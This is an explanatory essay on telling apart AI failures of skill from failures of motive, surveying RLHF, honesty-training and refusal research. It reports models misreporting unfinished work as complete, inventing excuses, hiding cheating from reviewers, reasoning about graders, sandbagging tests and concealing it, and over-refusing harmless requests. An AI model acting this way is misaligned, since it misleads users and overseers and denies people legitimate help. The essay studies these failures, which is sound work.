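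More training of the same kind won't close the gap. The stronger model already has full marks, so it would gain nothing by finishing the last three parts and would lose three points by admitting it skipped them. The weak model would have lost only one point by admitting its work was unfinished, so in this example the penalty for honesty grows with the model's skill at writing reports.

### Wrong answers that persuaded people

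Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to measure this effect on real people. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each answer it gave. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

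Thirty-five evaluators recruited through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers to the questions. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for judging correctly.

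The question-answering model was trained with one of two rewards. One imitated human judgments of this kind of answer, and the other general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The coding model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgments a good deal:

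| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss, even though they were still trying. They spent slightly longer on programs after training than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

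Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and it contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Before training, the model wrote a program that passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find because the code was clearly laid out.

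The question-answering half of this experiment has not held up well. While trying to build on it, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few hundred. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

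Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the one with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

Wen's team defends the setup in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They write that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from one reward model to imitate graders who have no time to read it. Many real graders do lack that time, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard, and a reader would not have guessed that the model was answering questions about stories it mostly hadn't seen.

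The original failure therefore looks partly like a skill problem, because the model lacked the passage whatever its aims were. The repair doesn't settle the question, because it both supplied the missing knowledge and changed what the reward could detect. The coding result is better supported. Cut-off inputs affected only about a third of those problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept the general worry that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

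### Reports of finished work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described his everyday use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects. His overall impression was that the models' ability to make work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially where the work was hard to check.

He found that Opus 4.5 regularly left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and then reported them as done. In one project, he asked it to reproduce a published AI paper and try some variations. He told it to be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. It tended to skip the tricky parts, where nobody could see at a glance whether the work was complete. Its reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with neat check marks.

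Greenblatt tried to stop this by making the model work through a checklist before finishing, but it invented reasons to skip steps, such as time limits that did not exist. He then set up the software so that the model could stop only after stating that it had completed the whole checklist, and sometimes it said so when it had not.

A quick look can miss such a failure, as one code conversion shows. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs instead of waiting for each to finish, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan, then added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that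 kept the old versions for compatibility.

When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it hadn't. He told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of this, again without mentioning the rest. He suspects one reason was that the tests called the old functions. Training may have taught the model to leave tests alone, since rewriting them is a common way to cheat.

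In other cases the model didn't report a problem. Greenblatt had AIs build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions in the first version revealed one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, he got a nicely formatted sample with no warning. When he asked whether there were any issues, the model immediately pointed out the problem. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and told him that the job was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the computers.

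Greenblatt found that having a second copy of the model review the first one's work helped, but the write-ups often convinced the reviewers too. Reviewers occasionally missed cheating even when he had told them exactly what kind to look for. When an agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a gentler review. Projects that involved cheating could look better after review than honest ones that had accomplished more. Once, he asked a model to merge several attempts at the same problem, and it didn't make clear that the best-scoring attempt was a blatant cheat, so he wasted time refining the combined version.

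This is mostly Greenblatt's own experience, and he gives few counts. He also uses the models in an unusual way, often leaving them to run unsupervised on tasks at the edge of their ability. He expects fewer of these problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary software.

Greenblatt is unsure which of his examples are motive problems. When a model swapped a hard requirement for an easier one, he suspected that it partly misunderstood the task and partly had learned in training that it could get away with the swap. A model that doesn't mention a flaw in someone else's work may not have noticed it. He is more confident that motive is the problem when agents cheat and then leave the cheating out of their reports, though he thinks learned habits explain this better than deliberate sabotage does.

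### How the wrong diagnosis confirms itself

A developer who believes a model's failures come from lack of skill will make the model more capable and then check whether it fails less. Suppose the old model fails 30 tasks out of 100 and the developer notices 24 of those failures. The new model fails 20, but its reports are more convincing, and the developer notices only 8. Known failures have dropped by two-thirds, which looks like strong support for the diagnosis, but actual failures have dropped by only one-third, and unnoticed failures have doubled from 6 to 12.

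If the developer also uses these judgments to decide what to reward in the next round of training, it will reward the model for those 12 pieces of bad work with good write-ups. Developers usually guard against a bad proxy reward by reading some examples, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human too, and an answer that fools the evaluators may also fool a developer.

The move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be a mild real-life case. Greenblatt saw the newer model leave far fewer tasks badly unfinished, but he attributed most of this to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Opus 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared its limit of 200,000 tokens, while Opus 4.6, with a limit of a million, tended to do so at around 500,000 to 700,000. He thought the underlying tendency had improved only moderately. A developer who tested both models on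 medium-sized tasks would have seen the problem nearly disappear and might have concluded that the old model had just needed a larger context window.

The same problem arises in legal work. Courts catch many invented precedents because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. A memo that cites only real decisions but omits the one that hurts the client's case is much harder to catch. The lawyer might learn of the omission from the other side months later, and the model's developer might never hear of it.

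### Models that own up

Encouragingly, the models in Greenblatt's account usually admitted an omission as soon as he asked about it. Asking takes little effort, and a developer could build the question into every task. The quick admissions also suggest a motive problem, since a model that can immediately list what it skipped had the information it needed to write an honest report. But the question may prompt the model to check its work properly for the first time, in which case it hadn't noticed the omission until then.

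Asking is a limited remedy because someone has to think of the question, and a model can read too much into it. When Greenblatt asked a model to look for problems in work that had none, it kept asking him where the problem was. On the tasks where concealment was worst, his mix of instructions and reviewers fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

Anthropic has since reported that its models have become much more likely to mention problems without being asked. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes a test in which the model receives the record of a coding session that went partly wrong, for example because some tests fail or a requested feature is missing. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job, and never asks about problems. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the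 time. The rate was 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026).

In a second test, the model has to calculate a figure from data with a few broken entries. The code it uses handles those entries badly, for instance by counting a failed measurement as zero. Earlier models most often failed by noticing that the method was questionable and reporting the resulting number anyway. Opus 4.5, one of the two models Greenblatt had complained about, was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 never reported a false number in this test.

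The second test is some of the best evidence that keeping quiet can be a motive problem. Anthropic makes the same point about Claude more generally. Early versions left out important information because they hadn't noticed it. Recent versions increasingly notice it and still leave it out, so Anthropic now thinks such omissions are often better described as alignment failures. The user gets the same incomplete report either way, and a developer who correctly diagnosed the early models could misdiagnose the recent ones by assuming the cause is the same.

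### Whether the gains came from capability or honesty

General capability does not explain Opus 4.8's result on honest reporting very well. Mythos Preview is more capable overall, but it left out important problems more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 is also more capable than Opus 4.8. Digital Applied reports that it scored 29.3% on a hard coding benchmark where Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Yet its rate of misleading summaries was 4.6%, slightly higher than Opus 4.8's.

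Opus 4.8's answers to factual questions are further evidence of this. It gave the fewest wrong answers of the six models that Anthropic compared, even though Mythos Preview knew more of the answers. The main reason was that Opus 4.8 declined to answer when it was unsure.

So the most likely cause is something in how Anthropic trained the model, though comparing releases can't show which change was responsible. Ability must also have helped somewhat, because a model can't report a broken test unless it recognizes that the test is broken. But once a model can recognize broken tests, more ability gives it no particular reason to report them.

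Later models have not improved in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a model that is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task. It is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when the harm seems low. Earlier in the year, an outside tester, Andon Labs, saw a similar reversal. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Opus 4.8 a step in the right direction on the firm's simulated business test and Fable 5 a step back. Early stopping also persists. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to its newest model, includes advice for when the model ends its turn before the work is done.

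The tests are also easier than the situations that worried Greenblatt. Anthropic describes them as relatively simple "toy" evaluations, much shorter than the long sessions in which Claude is most likely to leave things out. In the summary test, the model reports on a session it did not produce. If training rewarded the model for seeming to succeed, it may more readily admit that someone else's work is unfinished than admit the same of its own after hours of effort.

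Training seems to have been pushing Opus 4.8 that way. Early in training, the model sometimes reasoned about what a grader might check, even in tasks that never mentioned a grader. While adding a post to a business's social media schedule, for example, it listed what the grader would "probably" look for. Anthropic took this to mean that the model, at that stage, was putting the appearance of success ahead of actual success. It saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, and it found less misleading behavior than in earlier models. But *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the model's internal activity showed awareness of being graded even though neither the prompt nor the response mentioned it.

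A model that can recognize a grader may also recognize an honesty test. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from the model's behavioral audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. If awareness of being tested makes models more forthcoming, they may leave out more in ordinary work than the tests suggest.

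## What does honesty or refusal training do to a model that does not know?

A developer who assumes a motive behind a wrong answer trains the model to admit more often that it doesn't know. That works if the model was bluffing. If it had its facts wrong, the training can't supply the right ones. It can only make the model answer less often, and some of the answers it stops giving would have been right.

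### When abstaining pays

To train a model to abstain, for example by replying "I don't know," developers can change how they score its answers. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ, where λ is the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) calls this method Reinforced Hesitation and suggests a λ of 1 for a low-risk task such as homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

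If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 75% when λ is 3 and 90% when λ is 9. Most benchmarks score models with λ at 0, which makes the threshold zero, so any guess that might be right is worth making.

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant ten questions, and on each one the assistant has an 80% chance of being right. If it answers them all, it will get eight right and two wrong on average:

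| Penalty λ | Threshold | Reward for answering all ten | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 − 2 = 6 | Answering |
| 3 | 75% | 8 − 6 = 2 | Answering |
| 9 | 90% | 8 − 18 = −10 | Abstaining |

With λ at 9, the assistant learns to decline all ten questions. This prevents two wrong answers but also loses eight right ones, and the assistant's knowledge of the law does not change.

This may still be the right policy. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the lawyer is better off without the assistant's help. But a developer who chose the penalty because the assistant seemed to be bluffing has missed a better option, which is to give it a legal database. If the database raised the assistant's accuracy to 95%, answering would be worthwhile even at this penalty, earning an average total reward of 5 over the ten questions.

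The developer may not notice the loss if they count only wrong answers. Those fall from two to none, which looks like proof that the assistant could have been honest all along. But right answers also fall, from eight to none.

### The two parts of an invented answer

When a model invents an answer, it usually lacks a fact and bluffs instead of admitting it, as in the birthday test by Kalai and colleagues. Honesty training is a sensible remedy for the bluffing, which scoring can reward or discourage, but not for the missing fact.

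Sometimes a model lacks an ability rather than a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. Honesty training could at best have turned these answers into "I don't know," which would have been an improvement but would not have taught the model to count letters.

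There is good evidence that guessing is a disposition and not just a side effect of ignorance. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, internally register that a problem can't be solved but often leave this out of their answers, even though it is the information they need to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out something essential. Making models larger hardly helped them abstain. Training them to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in math and science, where that training is supposed to help most. If models guessed only because they lacked ability, we would expect more able models to guess less.

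Mohamadi and colleagues simply told 11 models the penalty for a wrong answer, a λ of between 1 and 100, and allowed them to abstain. On questions in school math, medicine and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a λ of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time scores −9.1 per question on average, so it would do better to abstain on every question.

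Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models have an ingrained habit of answering that instructions can't override. This is probably right, but a model might also have answered because it wrongly believed it was more than 99% accurate. In that case it would lack an ability, self-knowledge. The models they tested are also old. As the previous section described, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its wrong answers low mainly by declining when unsure.

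### How abstention spreads to what the model knows

The rule for when to answer assumes that the model can judge its chance of being right on each question. A model that can't may abstain on questions it would almost certainly have answered correctly.

A model faces 100 questions with a λ of 9. It has a 98% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 50% chance on the other 50. If it can tell the two groups apart, it will answer only the first 50, get 49 right and one wrong, and earn 49 − 9 × 1 = 40. If it can't, it has to treat every question as having a 74% chance of a right answer. Answering them all would earn 74 − 9 × 26 = −160, so it does better to decline them all, and the user loses the 49 right answers.

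Training can make this distinction even harder to draw. In a common method called R-Tuning, developers ask a model a large set of questions and check its answers. They keep the correct answer where the model was right, substitute "I don't know" where it was wrong, and fine-tune the model on the result. But a right answer may have been a lucky guess, and a wrong one may have been a fact the model knew but gave in the wrong format. The model then learns from similar questions with opposite labels. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that this noise makes the model decline questions it could answer and keep inventing answers to others.

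They tried to remove the noise with a probe that predicts, from the model's internal activity, whether it will get a question right. They fine-tuned only on the quarter of the questions on which the probe was most confident, all taken from TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. For Llama 3 8B, the table compares the result with ordinary R-Tuning and with a prompt that asks the model to abstain when unsure. Each cell gives two scores out of 100, the first for how well the model answers questions it could answer originally and the second for how well it abstains on the others.

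| Test | Prompt only | R-Tuning | Fine-tuning on the cleaned questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.7 / 35.3 | 77.3 / 71.6 | 80.9 / 73.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 61.4 / 56.3 | 47.0 / 78.1 | 54.0 / 78.4 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 83.3 / 5.6 | 69.9 / 58.2 | 81.9 / 58.5 |

On TriviaQA, R-Tuning made the model much better at abstaining and hardly affected its answers. On the two tests it had not trained for, search queries and science exams, the answering score fell by about 14 points, most likely because the model had started declining questions it used to answer. Cleaning the data recovered about half of the loss on search queries and most of it on science exams, and the abstention scores stayed about the same.

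The other model An and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B, gained less. On science exams, its answering score was lower with the cleaned data than with R-Tuning (81.8 against 86.5). So noisy labels seem to be only part of the problem.

### What happens as the penalty rises

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on school math problems with the same three-way reward. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. By the abstention rule, answering should therefore pay on average as long as λ stays below 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this level, then tested it on 500 new problems:

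| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The untrained model declined 2% of the problems, so the mild penalties changed very little. Under the severe penalty, the model declined almost everything, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training, even though it should have answered those under the rule.

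The run with a λ of 2.9 shows why the paper calls honesty a race. Its penalty required more accuracy than the model had at the start, but the model kept answering because its math improved during training and passed 75% within 40 steps. Under the severe penalty its math also improved, to 77% in one run and 80% in the other, but it needed 90%, and it stopped answering somewhere between steps 40 and 80. In this case, the severe penalty made the model withhold what it knew and also stopped it from improving, because a model that has stopped answering gets no more feedback on its answers.

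Abstention reached even the easy problems partly because a model uses the same network for all its answers, so training on one problem can change its behavior on the others. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect in models that check short computer programs for bugs. The models earned a reward for reporting a bug along with an input that made the program fail, and a smaller but certain reward for calling the program correct. The researchers then raised the reward for bug reports until attempting one on a faulty program earned, on average, three times as much as calling the program correct.

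After training, the models found more bugs, but they also reported bugs in correct programs more often. The share of correct programs judged correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. In one run, a model trained only on faulty programs ended up calling every correct program faulty. Training a model to say "I don't know" using only questions it can't answer might well go wrong in the same way.

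These models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results rest on one or two runs. But Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar in a different task. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out who is which, and the puzzles get much harder as more people are added.

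Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty λ of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, which is roughly what a developer would want.

With a penalty λ of 10, the model went through what the researchers call a "transient crisis." It was declining 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. With a λ of 20, it ended up declining everything. A developer who stopped the λ = 10 run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was far too high, and one who looked only at the finished model might never have known there was a problem.

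The puzzle model recovered from a penalty of 10, while the math model collapsed under 9.4, and the reason is not obvious. The puzzle model trained for longer and never completely stopped answering easy puzzles, so it may have had time to become good enough at the puzzles to recover. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the race they describe could explain the recovery.

Results on competition math show what the user gains and loses at each level. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters on it:

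| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The mild penalty eliminated one right answer for every five wrong ones it prevented. Compared with no penalty, the severe penalty eliminated about three right answers for every wrong one it prevented. This still increased the total reward, because a wrong answer subtracted ten times as much as a right one added, so the model was doing what its developers had asked for.

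Another experiment suggests that some models decline too often. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a λ of 1 and, whenever it declined a puzzle, asked again, up to 64 times. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. So it got about 79% of the puzzles it first declined and later answered right (15 of 19 percentage points), whereas at this penalty answering is worthwhile once the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The comparison is a little generous, because the model chose when to answer and might have done worse if forced to answer the first time, but it could clearly solve many of the puzzles it had declined.

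### Hedging and refusal

Hedging follows from similar arithmetic. Suppose a grader gives a small reward, h, to any answer with enough qualifications, because it is never quite wrong. Plain answers then earn a higher expected reward only when p is greater than (λ + h)/(1 + λ). With a λ of 9 and an h of 0.2, this threshold is 92%, so a model that is 91% sure learns to hedge. The lawyer gets a page of possibilities instead of the precedent, even though the developer's error count is very low.

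When deciding whether to refuse, a model may not know whether a request is harmful. Suppose it scores 1 for helping with a harmless request, 0 for refusing, and −99 for helping with a harmful request. It should then refuse unless it is at least 99% sure that the request is harmless. If it were 97% sure that a biology student's question about how a toxin damages cells was harmless, it would still refuse. Further refusal training raises the penalty but doesn't teach the model enough biology to recognize the question as ordinary coursework.

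Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is now rare on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates for recent models of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and at most 1.7% on two similar tests. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, the rates are 15.2% to 45.2%. Developers have evidently dealt with the kinds of mistake the older tests cover, but models still refuse many harmless requests that look dangerous in other ways.

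Models differ greatly in how often they refuse the same requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on identical prompts about biological research, some legitimate, some borderline, and some about work that could also be used to cause harm. Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused 0.6% of the prompts, and Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. The overall refusal rate was about 31%. Partial answers added another 15.8 percentage points, and they were more common on the legitimate prompts than on the riskiest ones.

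In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones. If its refusals had tracked danger, it would have refused the borderline prompts more often. These figures don't prove that a mistaken diagnosis led to the refusals, since a company may choose to be very cautious about biology. But a model that refuses safe requests more often than doubtful ones has trouble telling them apart, and stricter refusal training would not fix that.

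Some apparent refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. Claude Opus 5 appeared to refuse 23.6% of one difficult set of harmless prompts. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a filter run by the provider had blocked 17.4% of the prompts before the model could finish a reply, and the model itself had refused only 6.2%. Retraining the model to be less cautious would have targeted only about a quarter of the apparent refusals.

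### Is over-caution the smaller problem?

Before any honesty training, models are usually much too willing to answer. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Quit* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. They gave each puzzle to Qwen3-32B several times, counted it as solvable if the model got it right more than half the time, and compared this with the model's decision to answer or refuse. The model attempted a puzzle it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve in only 3.4%.

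The prompt seems to have invited the model to refuse, because models almost never refused without such an invitation. Without it, the imbalance would probably have been larger. Refusals also varied with difficulty, which the averages don't show. On the easiest puzzles, the model refused exactly the ones it couldn't solve. On the hardest, it refused only about 30% of the ones it couldn't solve and about 10% of the ones it could. Inviting refusal made the model somewhat more cautious about hard puzzles in general but didn't make it good at choosing which ones to refuse.

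This is a good argument for some honesty training, since a model that starts out six times as likely to be overconfident as over-cautious does a lot of bluffing that training could remove. But the figures describe a model before such training, and the danger comes from training too hard or for the wrong reason.

Guan and colleagues also showed that training can work without much loss. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. Their models never refused on their own, so at first the reward had no refusals to reinforce. To fix this, the researchers kept the reasoning from each failed attempt but replaced the final answer with an admission that the model couldn't solve the puzzle and a short account of how far it had got.

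Before training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gave a wrong answer instead of refusing on 65.5% of the puzzles it failed to solve. Training cut this to 7.0%, and cut the 14-billion-parameter version's rate from 78.6% to 1.0%. Both models still solved puzzles about as well as before, including sudoku, which had not been part of their training. This fits the abstention rule well, since the penalty was mild and the models learned to refuse in exactly the situations where they had failed.

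*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a way to train a model to be honest using its internal activity instead of scoring its answers. The researchers trained probes to detect dishonesty in that activity, then adjusted the model so that the probes would stop detecting it. They updated the probes after every adjustment because, in similar experiments on harmful answers, models had learned to evade fixed probes without behaving better. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and the model kept at least 95% of its performance on general tests.

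The researchers also report over-refusal of 6% or less, but this is weak evidence that honesty training needn't make a model overcautious. They measured it on other models, versions of Mistral and Llama that they had trained to be harmless, not honest. Those models hardly ever refused outright, even when a request was harmful. One of them, asked for instructions to make a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Since they so rarely refused at all, their low rate of over-refusal doesn't mean much.

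The honesty result is more convincing, but it concerns a different problem. A model that contradicts its own beliefs already has an answer it thinks is right, so changing its motive is the right remedy. The experiment does not show what the same training would do to a model that has no answer.

### Learning first, setting the threshold afterwards

A severe penalty can even weaken the ability it is meant to govern. Autor, Caplin and colleagues found this in image classifiers (*Misaligned by Design*, 2025). In one example, a system examines chest X-rays for pneumonia, and missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to build this ratio into training, so that the system's priorities match the doctor's.

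The researchers compared this with a system trained without the ratio. That system learned to estimate the probability of pneumonia as accurately as it could, and the researchers applied the ratio to its estimates afterwards. They then judged both systems by the doctor's standard, with missed cases counting 99 times as much. The system trained without the ratio did better at every stage and in every run. The researchers got the same result with a second kind of network on a standard set of everyday images.

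Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a system does in training. It learns to tell cases apart, and it chooses what to report about each one. The 99-to-1 ratio gives the right incentive for choosing but weakens the incentive for learning. Under the weighted training, the best output for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is q is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

For a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia this comes to 98%, and for one with a 70% chance it comes to 99.6%. The system reports near certainty for both patients, so it gains little from learning to distinguish them.

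A penalty for wrong answers could do something similar to a language model. With a λ of 9, a model should abstain unless its chance of being right is above 90%. It would earn 0 for abstaining at both 20% and 85%, so it would get no reward for improving from one to the other.

The developer could fix this by first training the model to give accurate probabilities, then setting the threshold for answering. The lawyer's assistant would learn to report that it is 80% sure. A homework app could then show its answers, while a tool for preparing court filings could hold them back or mark them for checking. The developer could move the threshold without retraining the model, and could still see that the assistant was right eight times out of ten. That makes it easier to notice that the assistant needs a better source of law rather than a stronger warning.

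The evidence for this comes from image classifiers, which produce a probability by default. Language models have to be trained to state one, and the results so far are less encouraging. On competition math, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with a model trained to state its confidence, to which they could apply any threshold. The two approaches did equally well when wrong answers carried no penalty, but the penalty-trained models did better when wrong answers were penalized, especially at high penalties. They also tried a single model whose prompt stated the size of the penalty. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for models trained separately at each one.

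As a compromise, Bottman and Oblomkov propose training leniently until the model's ability has improved and only then becoming strict. They tried this on a task where a model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules and can bluff by claiming it does. When the reward was strict from the start, the share of false statements that the model correctly rejected fell to 4–15% before partly recovering. When the model trained on a more generous reward first, the share stayed at 67% or above in all three runs. The equivalent for abstention, which they have not yet tried, would be to start with a low λ and raise it as the model learns.

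## How well can developers tell the two problems apart?

Either problem can produce the same invented precedent, so to find the cause, a developer has to change something about the situation or the model and see whether the failure changes too.

### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the model whether it finished the job, or whether the case it cited is real. A quick, accurate admission, like those Greenblatt got, points to motive. If the model repeats the false claim however the developer words the question, it may be unable to tell that the claim is false. But a model disposed to look successful might also repeat the claim, and the question can prompt a model to look for faults that aren't there.

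The developer can guard against false admissions by also asking about real precedents. If the assistant disowns 90 of 100 invented cases but only 5 of 100 real ones, it can tell them apart, at least when asked. If it disowns 60 of each, its admissions are uninformative, because it backs down under questioning just as often when the precedent is real.

Asking a model why it did something is even less reliable. *Why did my model do that* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email to investors. In the company's files, it found that the main client was using the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Asked to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors every time, legal compliance 97% of the time and ethical concerns 84% of the time. But the ethical problem had the most influence. Removing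 it from the files cut the warnings to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it did better, putting human rights first.

### Changing the stakes

A model that lacks an ability lacks it whether or not anyone is checking, so a developer can test for motive by keeping the task the same and changing what the model stands to gain or what it believes the developer wants. If the failure rate changes, that suggests motive. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence of a lack of skill.

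To test the case of the invented precedent, the developer could tell the assistant in half the trials that a clerk will look up every citation, and in the other half that nobody will. If inventions fall from 30% to 5% when a clerk is checking, while the assistant still cites the real cases it knows, then it could have held back all along. If the rate stays the same, the assistant may be unable to tell which citations it invented, or its habit of answering may be too strong for a warning to change. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues told about heavy penalties also kept answering.

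*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to rule out ability as an explanation for harmful choices. Each of its 5,874 test tasks offers a model two tools, one safe and one harmful. The model is told that either would complete the task and is warned against using the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors that are not the model's fault, while pressure builds from a source such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Since both tools are equally easy to call, choosing the harmful one should reflect a disposition. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of this tendency.

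Their results also show how hard it is to rule out ability completely as an explanation. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocuous name, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. They call this shallow alignment. But if the model judged danger mostly by the name and had not grasped the warnings, its problem was partly a lack of understanding.

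A separate control can check whether a model misunderstood the question. The researchers who ran the email experiment also gave DeepSeek's R1 model a simple math test and asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious. In a note in R1's files, an earlier copy of the model explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 hid this in 46.9% of runs. It might have thought that the note didn't count as part of the test, so the researchers tried a version in which the earlier copy had tampered for fun. R1 then had little reason to hide anything, and it answered "no" in only 1 of 86 runs, which shows that it had understood the question.

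Next, the researchers changed the note's author to a whistleblowing developer, and R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4%. Other models' rates fell by half at most. R1's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own past behavior, a motive few people would have guessed.

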